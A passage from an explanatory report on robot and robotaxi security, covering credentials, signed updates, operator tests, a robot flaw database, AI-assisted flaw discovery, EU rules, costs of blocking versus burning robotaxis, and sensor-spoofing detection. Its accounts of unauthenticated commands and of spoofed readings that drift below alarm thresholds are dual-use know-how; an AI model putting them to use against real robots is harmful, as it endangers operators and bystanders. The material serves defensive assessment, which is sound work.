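The remedy is to give every robot its own credentials, so that someone who takes one apart and copies its credentials can't use them on the others. According to Sabouri, Boston Dynamics does this with its Spot robot, while Unitree's robots have had the same credentials across the fleet. Sabouri also describes a 2025 discovery that Unitree robots kept a permanent connection to the manufacturer's servers, possibly without the operator's knowledge. An assessor should therefore record every outside server the robot contacts during a normal day and ask the vendor to explain each one.

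### Updates

Updates fix flaws, but they also give an attacker a way to replace the robot's software. A robot should install only updates that carry a valid digital signature from the manufacturer. A simple checksum detects accidental damage to the file, but it doesn't protect against tampering, because anyone who alters the file can calculate a new checksum.

How quickly a flaw can be fixed depends largely on where it is. SharkNinja could correct its servers once for all its customers. A flaw in firmware remains on each robot until the new version is installed, and an operator with 100 robots may need several nights to update them without interrupting work. Some flaws will never be fixed. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Forescout found flaws in discontinued devices while testing generally available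 AI models. A robot whose maker has closed has the same problem, and its owner may have to disconnect it from every network or retire it.

Updates can stop robots by accident too. If the power fails halfway through, a badly designed robot may not start again. The operator should update one robot first, repeat the main tests on it, and keep the previous software version available.

### Tests for an operator

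Operators can check most of these safeguards without breaking into anything. They should run the tests on their own robots, on a separate network, with the wheels off the ground or the arm's power limited. Testing the vendor's cloud service requires written permission from its owner.

| Test | Good result |
|---|---|
| Start wireless setup from an unknown phone | The robot refuses unless someone has pressed a button on it |
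| Send a stop command without logging in | The robot ignores it and alerts the operator |
| Open a second control session during a task | The robot refuses it, or the operator sees it and can end it |
| Connect a laptop to each network port | The laptop cannot read or send internal messages |
| Register two robots to two accounts and try to command one from the other's account | The cloud service refuses |
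| Offer the robot an update file with one altered byte | The robot rejects the file and keeps working |
| Disconnect the operator's controller | The robot carries out its fail-safe response, and the same operator can reconnect |

Recovery takes longer after an intrusion than after most sensor interference. A jammed robot can resume work once the signal returns, but a hacked robot can't be trusted until someone reinstalls its software and replaces its passwords and keys. The assessor should time this procedure on one robot, starting from a saved copy of the software and settings, and should record a missing copy as a problem.

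### What a count of known flaws can show

On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, published an open database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs on them. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarizes the group's first analysis, which uses data up to November 16. Of the 1,134 records assessed, 897 (79.1 percent) describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

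Most of those records are not about robots, so the 79.1 percent is a poor estimate for robots. For the 255 robot-specific records, the group instead counted the flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user, and found 167, or 65.5 percent. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, or 49.8 percent, compared with 90 percent for AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but not all of these effects have been demonstrated.

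The figures support putting network tests before tests that involve opening the robot. They do not show how likely a particular robot is to be attacked, for several reasons:

- A record counts a flaw, not the machines that have it. One flaw may affect 50 laboratory robots and another several hundred thousand vacuums.
- Researchers find flaws where they look. A maker that pays for reports, as Unitree paid Laflamme, may collect many records, while a maker whose robots nobody has examined has none.
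- A network flaw is not always reachable from the internet. The robot may be on a closed factory network, where the attacker would first need another way in.
- A disclosed flaw is not an attack. INCIBE lists no known exploitation of any of the three Vision 60 flaws from July.

The figure for fixes could also be too low or too high. A maker may have corrected a flaw without announcing it, leaving the database without confirmation. Conversely, MITRE's *CVE-2026-12989*, the official record of the Vision 60's missing login, labels INCIBE's advisory as a "patch", although the advisory reports no solution. A program that relied on such labels would count the flaw as fixed. An operator should look up each robot model by name and ask the vendor which firmware version contains the fix.

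VicOne, a company that sells robot security products, helped build the database, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. However, the database is open, so other researchers can check the counts. The problem is older than the database. IOActive (2026), a security firm, says it found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots in 2017.

### AI tools that search for flaws

Until recently, the main protection for some robots was that few people understood them. In March 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how far AI weakens that protection. They gave an AI tool called CAI the names of three consumer products: a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. The tool looked for network connections and tested them for weaknesses. A person guided it and intervened for safety when a test reached the makers' servers.

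The team reports 38 flaws and rates 30 of them critical or high in severity. Most were basic, such as missing logins and shared passwords. On the lawnmower, credentials shared across the whole fleet exposed 267 connected machines. The window cleaner accepted motor commands without a login. The researchers warn that a stranger within Bluetooth range might switch off the suction that holds it to the glass, which could make it fall from a building.

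The researchers argue that such findings would previously have taken months of specialized work, but they also report that an independent human-led team got similar results on the same exoskeleton in about five hours. They estimate that CAI was three to five times as fast as experts, but they did not time the work under controlled conditions. Two of the exoskeleton's 12 flaws were not confirmed with a working attack. Most of the researchers work for or with Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI.

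More importantly, the tool needed very little to start with. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (2026) reports similar progress with connected devices in general. Kim and colleagues found that attackers who know nothing about a drone's setup succeed less often than those who do. That gap shrinks if an AI tool can work out the setup for them.

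Operators and manufacturers can use the same tools before an attacker does, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that the robot is secure. In a test Anthropic published in December 2026, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known past bugs without hints, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. An assessor can plant a few harmless faults in a test copy of the software and count how many the tool finds.

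### What the rules require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty also covers products that were already on the market.

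The reporting duty covers vulnerabilities that a malicious actor has exploited, and there is no public evidence that one exploited the flaws in the Unitree, Ghost Robotics or Shark machines. The duty would therefore not have revealed those flaws, even if it had applied in the summer.

From December 11, 2027, the act requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and protection against unauthorized access. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. A control system with no login would probably not meet these requirements. The act excludes type-approved road vehicles, which have their own cybersecurity rules, and products developed exclusively for defense, so it will not cover some robotaxis and military robots.

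The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 20, 2027. Its section on protection against corruption requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, which would help an engineer find an altered safety setting.

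ISO 10218:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its two parts cover the robot itself and the complete installation around it. The 2025 edition replaced the 2011 edition and added cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects safety. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and the standard does not apply to delivery robots, drones or household machines.

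The Machinery Regulation and ISO 10218 are mainly about preventing injury. A factory arm that an intruder can halt at will might still meet both if its brakes always hold it safely in place. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to protect the availability of a product's essential functions, including against denial-of-service attacks. An operator who buys robots before that requirement takes effect can put it in the purchase contract, along with a minimum period of security updates and a deadline for fixing any flaw that lets a stranger stop the robot.

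## Comparing the cost of a forced stop with the cost of physical damage

Testing usually finds more ways to stop a robot than the operator can afford to fix. To choose which to fix, the operator needs to compare the cost of each kind of stop with the cost of a smashed or burned robot.

### What goes into the cost

The same formula works for both kinds of incident:

cost = hours lost × earnings per hour + call-out + cleaning or repair + disruption to others

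The hours lost run from when the robot stops working until it is available again, including any trip to the depot. Earnings per hour are the fares or delivery fees the robot would have earned, minus the expenses avoided while it is stopped, such as electricity. A robot that stops at four in the morning, when nobody wants a ride, may lose no earnings. The call-out is the price of sending a worker or a tow truck, and repair includes the price of a replacement if the robot can't be fixed.

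Disruption to others is mostly time that people lose in traffic. The operator rarely pays for it, so it needs its own line.

The formula leaves out injuries because any dollar value for a serious one would make the other terms negligible. An assessor should record danger to people separately, along with the effort and access an attacker needs, the number of robots affected at once, whether the effect is reversible, and how easily the police can trace the person responsible.

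### One blocked car and one burned car

The table compares two hypothetical incidents involving the same model of robotaxi. In the first, someone traps an empty car with a traffic cone, and a worker frees it half an hour later. In the second, someone burns a car, and the operator replaces it after 30 days. Public figures for a robotaxi's price, hourly earnings and call-out costs are scarce, so every figure in the table is an assumption, including $20 an hour for other people's time and a 16-hour working day for each car.

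| Item (all figures assumed) | Blocked car | Burned car |
|---|---|---|
| Hours lost × earnings per hour | 0.5 × $25 = $12.50 | 480 × $25 = $12,000 |
| Call-out | $60 | $2,000 |
| Cleaning or repair | $0 | $150,000 |
| Disruption to others | 20 people × 10 minutes = $67 | 300 people × 20 minutes = $2,000 |
| Total | about $139 | $166,000 |

The earnings figure can be roughly checked against Waymo's mileage. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. Spread over the 3,871 cars in the June 2026 recall, that is about nine miles for each hour of a 16-hour day. At that rate, a car earning $25 an hour earns about $2.70 a mile, including empty trips. The fleet has probably grown since June, which would lower the mileage per car.

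On these figures, one burned car costs as much as about 1,200 blocked ones. The ratio depends mainly on the price of the car. If the car is worth only $75,000, the ratio falls to about 650. If the blocked car stands for three hours and delays others six times as much, the stop costs $535, and the burned car still costs 310 times as much.

Lost fares make up only 9 percent of the cost of blocking the car, so an operator who counted only fares would badly underestimate the cost of a stop. Nearly half the cost falls on other people.

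### The Denver egg attacks

Waymo started offering rides in Denver in September 2026. That autumn, a man with a beard and a brown ponytail repeatedly trapped its cars and threw eggs at them. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a news report based on police records. According to the report, the man stopped his car in front of a Waymo and surrounded it with orange cones from his trunk so that it could not move. He threw the eggs either from his seat or after getting out, then left in a silver Toyota Corolla.

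The usual figure is at least 30 attacks. Stumpf attributes it to the police, but the report that Slashdot quotes attributes it to Waymo and adds that a company investigator had reported only seven attacks to the police. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, places seven in October alone. Waymo therefore seems to be the only source for the rest of the count. Waymo is well placed to count attacks because its cars film their surroundings, but it also has an interest in showing that the problem is serious.

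The police had photos and video of the man and had traced his Corolla to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. Tangermann suggests he may resent driverless taxis for that reason, but nobody has established his motive. The published accounts do not identify him.

Prosecutors declined to bring charges. Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the Denver District Attorney's Office, told the *Denver Post* that they did not believe a crime had taken place "because there was no damage". He told *Denverite* that they were still collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to stop the attacks. Waymo disagreed that there had been no damage, saying it had taken the affected cars out of service and paid to clean them.

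Accounts of the cleaning bill differ. Tangermann gives roughly $2,000 as Waymo's total cost for all the incidents, and Slashdot also gives about $2,000 for cleaning. Stumpf writes that Waymo had to pay "up to $2,000" to clean the cars, which could mean a maximum for each car. All three rely on what Waymo told other news organizations, and none settles the question. A total seems more likely, because it comes to about $67 for each of 30 attacks, while $2,000 is a lot for washing egg off one car. But cleaning lidar and camera windows takes more care than cleaning paint, so a maximum of $2,000 per car can't be ruled out.

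The attacks probably cost less than one burned car under either reading of the $2,000 figure. If each egged car was out of service for four hours, and the other assumptions are the same as for the blocked car, the 30 attacks would have cost $6,800 before cleaning. Cleaning raises the total to $8,800 if the $2,000 covered everything, or to at most $66,800 if it was the maximum per car. The total is therefore between 5 and 40 percent of the assumed cost of a burned car. At the lower figure, the man would have to keep egging cars at the same rate for more than four years to cause as much cost as one fire.

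Someone did this in another city before Denver. The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021) describes a man who followed Waymo's vans in his car all day to egg several of them.

### When nothing is broken

Vandalism laws generally require damage. A car that stands between cones for half an hour loses its owner money but needs no repair. KQED reports that the activists who put cones on robotaxis in 2023 would speak to reporters only anonymously because they were unsure of their legal position.

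The legal gap is narrower than the Denver case may suggest and mainly concerns people who stop a robot with an ordinary object without damaging it. Laws against jamming apply whether or not anything is damaged, and breaking into someone else's computer is usually a crime in itself. Blocking a street may also violate traffic rules or a city ordinance, which could be why the Denver prosecutors turned to the City Attorney.

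Operators can make such cases easier to pursue by saving the video of each stop, the time the robot was available again, and the invoices for the call-out and cleaning. The egg would still not count as damage, but these records would show a court or a city lawyer what the owner had lost.

Even visible damage does not guarantee a serious charge. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a May 2026 attack in San Francisco in which two people shattered the windshield of a stopped Waymo with a passenger in the front seat. The passenger was trapped for about ten minutes and could not get customer service to move the car. The police classified the attack as malicious mischief. Waymo refused to give the passenger the car's video, and according to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges. A robot's cameras therefore help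 trace an attacker only if the operator is willing to share the footage.

### Burned cars, torn-off sensors and slashed tires

In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco set a Waymo robotaxi on fire and destroyed it. Fortune (2024) could not establish whether the crowd was hostile to robotaxis or a celebration had got out of hand. Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* called the fire "a bit of overkill", because protesters had already found that a cone would disable a car until someone removed the cone. The fire cost the owner more than a cone would have, almost entirely because the damage could not be reversed.

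People burned several more Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that no Waymo riders or employees were hurt, but the police warned people to stay away because burning lithium-ion batteries give off toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride. Such a fire endangers firefighters and bystanders even when the car is empty.

Other attacks damage only part of the car. A bystander's video showed a man climbing onto a Waymo in East Hollywood in July 2026 and pulling devices off its roof. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that police arrested him on suspicion of vandalism. Tangermann also mentions a woman's arrest over slashed tires on more than a dozen cars.

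Repair bills from such attacks rarely become public, so these costs are also assumptions. If new roof sensors and their calibration cost $10,000, the tow $300, and five missed working days $2,000, the total is $12,300, about as much as 90 blocked cars would cost. A slashed tire might cost $250 to replace, plus $150 for the call-out and $150 for six lost hours, for a total of $550.

A dozen slashed tires would therefore cost about $6,600, slightly less than the lower estimate for the Denver attacks. Police made an arrest over the tires, but the Denver prosecutors did not consider the egg attacks a crime. The legal response can depend more on whether an attack breaks something than on how much the owner loses.

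A forced stop can also make damage easier. The man in Denver trapped each car before throwing eggs at it, and the passenger in San Francisco could not escape his attackers by driving away. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a crowd in which men climbed onto a Waymo and jumped off while three of the cars stood still. The cars could hardly have driven off safely with people on the roof. An operator who wants less vandalism should still look at how long its robots stay trapped by a crowd, since some of the repair costs result from the stop.

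### What stoppages cost without an attacker

The largest recent stoppages had no attacker, but they give some idea of the disruption that interference with many cars at once might cause. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Afterwards, dozens of Waymo cars were stuck in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). One witness saw about 20, while Waymo said "several". A line of them blocked a connecting road. Waymo confirmed that some had run out of battery and needed towing but did not say how many, according to Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026).

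Many people in the area also lost phone service, which can cut a car off from remote help. Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. If 30 assistants needed ten minutes per car, the last ten cars would wait half an hour for help, and all 100 would be moving again after 40 minutes, provided each needed help only once and had somewhere to go. A shortage of assistants alone therefore does not easily explain why cars stood until their batteries were empty. The traffic jam and the lost phone service probably mattered more.

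Waymo's share of the blame for the gridlock is disputed. Uber told city officials that a few obstructions can affect a whole road network when there are few ways in or out, and blamed Waymo for several of the obstructions. By its figures, 66 percent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less at 9 p.m., twice as bad as during an air show the previous October. But Uber competes with Waymo, and its figures don't separate the causes of the slow traffic. The bridge was also closed, and more people had come by car than expected. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, wanted the state to consider banning Waymo during major events, but he called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

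Nobody has published the total cost of that night. Suppose 40 cars lost three hours each and ten needed a $300 tow. Waymo would have lost $3,000 in earnings and $3,000 in towing fees. If the stalled cars also delayed 5,000 people by an hour each, the public would have lost $100,000 worth of time, and Waymo would have borne about 6 percent of the total. The 5,000 is a guess, but the public's loss would exceed Waymo's if as few as 301 people were delayed by an hour. An empty Waymo also caught fire that night. If the fire destroyed it, that one car probably cost the company far more than all the stranded ones.

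Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that manual overrides for emergency services reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A working override would let a police officer move a stopped car without waiting for Waymo, which would reduce the hours lost and the disruption to others. Lurie also asked for proof that the cars can cope with large incidents, citing a citywide power outage the previous December, when Waymo's cars caused gridlock at intersections whose traffic lights were out.

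Waymo chose to pause its Bay Area robotaxi service at about 11 a.m. on November 18, 2026, after heavy rain flooded streets, and the service was still paused at 3 p.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that one car blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere in San Francisco. The entry relies on press reports and has not yet been supported by a regulator's document.

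If 1,000 cars would normally have been working, a four-hour pause cost up to $100,000 in lost earnings. The loss over those four hours was probably smaller, because Waymo had already reduced its fleet in response to the forecast, but the pause lasted longer than four hours. Pausing early keeps stalled cars out of the streets, but Waymo bore most of the loss from this pause. On July 4, other people probably bore most of the loss.

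Closing a service also hurts its riders. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transportation technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping autonomous vehicles away from major events could work briefly but not permanently, because people such as janitors and emergency room staff still have to get to and from work.

### Whether tampering is worse than damage

For a single robotaxi, physical damage is far worse than tampering, as the blocked and burned cars show. For a whole fleet, tampering could be worse because it is cheap, repeatable and able to reach many robots, but this depends on how many robots stop, for how long, and where.

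| | Blocking with a person or object | Jamming or software intrusion | Smashing or burning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and access | Little effort, at the robot | Equipment or skill, within signal range or over a network | Little to moderate effort, at the robot |
| Robots affected at once | Usually one, or more if it blocks the street | All those in range, or possibly a whole fleet | Usually one, several in a riot |
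| Time out of service | Minutes to hours | Until the signal ends and the robot restarts, longer after an intrusion | Hours for a tire, weeks for a burned car |
| Repair cost | None, or cleaning | Usually none, unless the robot falls or crashes | Hundreds of dollars up to the full price |
| Reversibility | Ends when someone clears the way | Usually ends with the signal, but an intrusion requires clean software | Requires repair or replacement |
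| Traceability | Often good, because the robot films the person | Often poor, because the source may be out of sight | Often good, and damage gives the police a clear offense |
| Danger to people | Trapped passengers, blocked emergency vehicles | The same, and falling drones | Fire, toxic gas, broken glass |

A prank in October 2025 showed that people can occupy many robots without touching any of them. Futurism's *End of the Road* describes how a group ordered dozens of Waymo cars to the same dead end. The company then disabled rides within two blocks until the morning. No car needed repairs, and the closure lasted longer than the prank. The cost was probably small, because the cars could still earn money elsewhere.

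Interference would have to be on a much larger scale to cost as much as one burned car. If 1,000 parked robotaxis were kept out of service, their lost earnings would reach $166,000 after about six hours and 40 minutes. If the same cars stopped in traffic and each needed a visit from a worker, the cost would reach $139,000 even if every visit ended within half an hour. No operator could send 1,000 workers that quickly, so the real cost would be higher. An intruder in the fleet's servers might be able to cause such a stop, but there is no well-documented case of a deliberate fleet-wide attack on robotaxis to base a cost estimate on.

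Destroying one machine can also take others out of service. If an operator withdrew 100 cars from a neighborhood for a day after a fire, it would lose another $40,000 in earnings, on the same assumptions. A comparison that includes the cost of a fleet-wide pause after tampering should also include the cost of one after arson.

The price of the robot also changes the result. Suppose a sidewalk robot costs $5,000 to replace and earns $10 an hour. A half-hour stop with a $40 call-out costs $45, while destroying the robot costs about $6,000 if the replacement takes 100 working hours to arrive. Destroying one robot therefore costs as much as about 130 stops, compared with 1,200 for the robotaxi, so needless stops matter relatively more for cheap robots. For drones, a forced stop and physical damage can be the same incident, as in Hong Kong, where suspected jamming led to losses of about US$2,770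 a drone.

Tampering with a robot can cost a factory more than destroying it. For example, a $50,000 arm might work on an assembly line that earns $20,000 an hour. If workers can install a spare in four hours, destroying the arm costs $130,000. If an intruder alters its software and engineers need eight hours to reinstall and check everything, the stop costs $160,000, even though the arm is undamaged. Recovering in two hours would cut that to $40,000. The operator can compare the recovery time measured in software tests with the time needed to swap the arm.

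To decide where to spend money first, an operator should multiply the cost of each kind of incident by how often it happens. A robotaxi fleet with 200 blocked cars a year would lose about $28,000 annually. One burned car every five years would cost a similar amount, about $33,000 a year on average, even though each fire costs 1,200 times as much as each blocked car. The frequencies are assumed too, but an operator can count its own stops, and that count will usually be more reliable than any estimate of how often fires will happen.

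## Detecting tampering and keeping the robot working

Once an operator knows which stops do the most harm, it can choose defenses against them by deciding which sensors to duplicate, how sensitive to make the alarm, and what the robot should do when the alarm goes off. Poor choices can cause more stops than the tampering itself.

### How many false readings a robot can correct

Suppose three sensors measure a robot's distance from a wall as 10.0, 10.1 and 50 meters. The mean is 23.4 meters, which is badly wrong even though two of the sensors are right. The median, or middle value, is 10.1 meters. If the false reading rose from 50 to 5,000, the mean would be 1,673 meters and the median would stay the same. But if two of the three sensors read 50, the median would be 50 too.

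Taking the median works only when all the sensors measure the same thing, but a robot has to combine positions, speeds and rotations. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out when software can still recover a robot's true state, such as its position and speed. In their model, a matrix *A* turns the state at one moment into the state at the next, and a matrix *C* turns the state into the readings that untampered sensors would give. An attacker can add errors of any size to the readings of up to *s* sensors, but must attack the same sensors throughout.

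Take two possible states that differ by *z*, and count the sensors whose readings would differ at least once during *T* time steps:

*N*(*z*) = number of sensors *i* for which (*CA*ᵏ*z*)ᵢ ≠ 0 for some *k* from 0 to *T* − 1

The software can always recover the true state if, and only if,

*N*(*z*) > 2*s* for every *z* ≠ 0.

Any two different states must produce different readings in more than 2*s* sensors, where *s* is the number of sensors that may be false. For example, suppose that two sensors may be false and that two positions differ in the readings of only four sensors. If two of those readings fit one position and two fit the other, no calculation can determine which pair is false. If the positions differed in a fifth sensor's reading as well, at least three of the five readings would fit the true position.

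The false sensors must therefore always be fewer than half. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every system reaches this limit, so it can correct one false sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six. "Almost every" here refers to randomly chosen matrices, and a real robot can easily be an exception. For example, a robot might have one position sensor and two speed sensors. If the position reading is five meters off from the start, the speed readings fit the false position as well as the true one. Only the position sensor registers the difference, so the robot cannot correct even one false reading, although it could with three position sensors.

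Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data can take too much computing to be practical, because the number of combinations doubles with each added sensor. Fawzi and colleagues propose minimizing the total size of the disagreements instead, which is much faster but may correct fewer false sensors. For the three distances to the wall, this method gives their median.

Their condition assumes that honest sensors have no noise. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) allowed for noise and tested a related method on a real drone. The software computes where the drone would be for each set of sensors that could be intact. It then changes the flight command as little as possible while keeping the drone inside its permitted area from every one of those positions, so it doesn't need to identify the correct one. This requires different readings in more than *s*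 sensors instead of more than 2*s*, so two position sensors can be enough to cope with one false one. Under attack, the drone left its permitted area without the filter and stayed inside with it.

The method protects people outside the boundary better than it protects the delivery. If the boundary is at 50 meters and the two sensors report 20 and 48 meters, the drone has to fly as if it were at 48. When no command is safe for all the possible positions, the software makes the drone hold still. Someone who can falsify one position sensor may therefore still be able to force the drone to stop.

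### Why three gyroscopes may count as one

The number *s* counts false sensors, but an attacker may corrupt several with one signal. Kim and colleagues describe a typical drone as having three gyroscopes, three accelerometers, two compasses and two GNSS receivers. Its software computes a separate estimate for each set of inertial sensors and uses only the one that best fits the measurements. This works well when one gyroscope breaks, but it does not help if the same sound disturbs all three.

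Buying different models of sensor makes it less likely that an attack will disturb several sets at once. Each model may be sensitive to a different pitch, and sounds at several pitches can partly cancel one another, which is why nobody in the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed had disturbed more than one set at a time. Fiber-optic gyroscopes, which measure rotation with light, are immune to these sound attacks but cost more. Metal shielding protects against electromagnetic noise, but enclosing the whole control board traps heat.

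An assessor can account for weaknesses that sensors share by counting possible causes of failure instead of devices. A robot with two GNSS receivers and a camera that recognizes landmarks has three position sensors, but radio interference can falsify two of them, so the robot cannot correct a single attack on GNSS. Replacing one receiver with a lidar that matches its readings to a map would fix this.

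Many small drones have too few sensors for these methods. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that they must often rely on simple signal checks, which a sophisticated spoofer can evade. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) tested four real vehicles. Each had only one GPS receiver, and one of the drones had only one sensor of each type.

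Drones that check their positions against one another can miss false signals that shift the whole formation by the same amount, because the distances between them still look right. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) proposes giving some of the drones a position reference that does not depend on GNSS. In a simulation of eight drones, this cut the GNSS error from about 10.1 meters to 0.39 meters for the drones without such a reference.

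### Two ways to raise an alarm

A robot can also check a single sensor against a prediction. If it was at the 100-meter mark a tenth of a second ago and is moving at 1.5 meters a second, it should now be at 100.15 meters. The residual is the difference between the reading *z*ₜ and the prediction *p*ₜ:

*r*ₜ = *z*ₜ − *p*ₜ

A threshold test raises an alarm when a single residual is too large:

|*r*ₜ| > *τ*

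A cumulative-sum test adds up smaller residuals over time. It starts with *S*₀ = 0 and calculates

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + |*r*ₜ| − *b*)

It raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *b* is slightly larger than the usual residual, so in normal operation the sum keeps falling back to zero.

Suppose the usual residual is 0.3 meters, and the engineer sets *τ* = 2, *b* = 0.5 and *h* = 3. A steady residual of 0.8 meters would never trigger the threshold test, but it adds 0.3 to the sum at each check, so the cumulative-sum test raises an alarm at the eleventh check. A single bad reading with a residual of 1.9 meters adds 1.4, which disappears after seven normal checks. A sudden jump of ten meters triggers both tests at once.

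### The price of false alarms

A robot that checks its sensors ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm and the robot stops each time, it will stop needlessly about three times a shift. A fleet of 50 robots would stop about 144 times. If a worker needed ten minutes to restart each one, restarting them would take three people the entire shift.

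Engineers often set a threshold at three standard deviations. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, 0.27 percent of them will exceed it in either direction, which is 778 alarms a shift. Lowering the false alarm rate to one in 100,000 takes a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations. Real residuals usually fit a normal distribution less well, because wheels slip and wind gusts push drones around, so the operator has to measure the false alarm rate on ordinary drives. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checks without an alarm, or a little over eight hours of driving. It takes longer if bad readings come in bursts.

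Requiring two alarms in a row probably wouldn't prevent false alarms caused by wind, because a gust lasts much longer than the tenth of a second between checks and would trigger both. The requirement would work better if false alarms were independent. If each check then had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, two in a row would occur only about once in a million checks.

A better method is to confirm the alarm with a separate diagnosis. DeLorean, a system by Dash and colleagues that runs on the vehicle, does this whenever a detector raises an alarm. The diagnosis uses how the errors developed over the last few steps to calculate which sensors most likely caused them. In simulated flights with no attack and a wind of 15 kilometers an hour, three simpler methods wrongly blamed a sensor in 15 to 20 percent of missions, compared with 5 percent for DeLorean. Each percentage comes from only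 20 missions, so the difference is three or four false alarms versus one.

How much a false alarm disrupts a mission also depends on what the robot does next. In the same experiment, unnecessary recovery maneuvers delayed missions by more than 10 percent on average with the simpler methods and by about 1 percent with DeLorean. An operator can use a much more sensitive alarm if the robot responds by slowing down for a few seconds than if it stops and waits for a person.

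### The largest error that can go unnoticed

Every alarm has to allow for normal noise, so a false reading that changes slowly enough can stay within the allowance. Sensor fusion can make such a reading harder to detect. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes how the software mixes a slightly false GPS position into its position estimate. The software then bases its next prediction on that estimate, so the prediction drifts along with the false signal and the difference between the two, called the residual, stays small.

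To judge a detector, an operator needs to know both what share of attacks it catches and how far off the robot's position can be before the alarm goes off. Suppose a sidewalk robot compares GNSS with its wheel encoders and raises an alarm when they differ by two meters. If wheel slip adds an error of up to one meter over the same stretch, the GNSS position could be wrong by as much as three meters without an alarm. That error could put the robot in the road if the sidewalk is two meters wide, but it would hardly matter in a large empty yard.

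Dash and colleagues measured how quickly tampering is detected in DeLorean. When they added a small constant error to all the sensors at once, the detector detected it within 3.3 seconds. Detecting a small error in GPS alone took 15 to 18 seconds. When they increased the error gradually, a simulated drone strayed 3.28 meters from its path before the alarm. DeLorean still recovered, and for a drone in open air that distance is less than the ordinary error of many GPS receivers.

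According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defenses for single drones ignore position errors of up to about 10 meters because these look like normal GPS inaccuracy. In a swarm, however, each drone adjusts its flight to its neighbors, so a small error in one drone's position can make others collide. Even smaller errors can be dangerous for a legged robot. Sabouri warns that small errors in the timing of its steps can look like ordinary noise while they erode its balance over several strides, until it cannot avoid falling.

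An assessor can find the figure by adding a slowly growing error to recorded or simulated readings and noting the true position when the alarm sounds. The test should cover several rates of drift, since the fastest is rarely the worst. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) sets a mathematical upper limit on the error.

### What to do after an alarm

| Response | When it works | Main drawback |
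|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is stable at rest and not in the way | Lost time, and the attacker can do it again |
| Slow down | The robot can still detect obstacles | Position errors keep growing with distance |
| Drop the suspect sensor | Other sensors can replace it | Dropping a good sensor can cause a crash |
| Estimate from a model | The interference is brief | The error grows every second |
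| Call a person | The radio link works and someone is free | Delay and wages |

Slowing down mainly shortens a robot's braking distance. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 meters to stop from 2 m/s, but only half a meter from 1 m/s. Slowing down does little to improve position estimates based on wheel rotation, because their error depends on distance traveled, not speed.

Dropping a sensor keeps the robot working if the software drops the right one. In tests by Kim and colleagues, ArduPilot crashed partly because it dropped the good sensors. In simulated attacks on one to four types of sensor, DeLorean identified the affected ones in 95 percent of cases on average, compared with 56 to 62.5 percent for methods that only compared each residual with a threshold.

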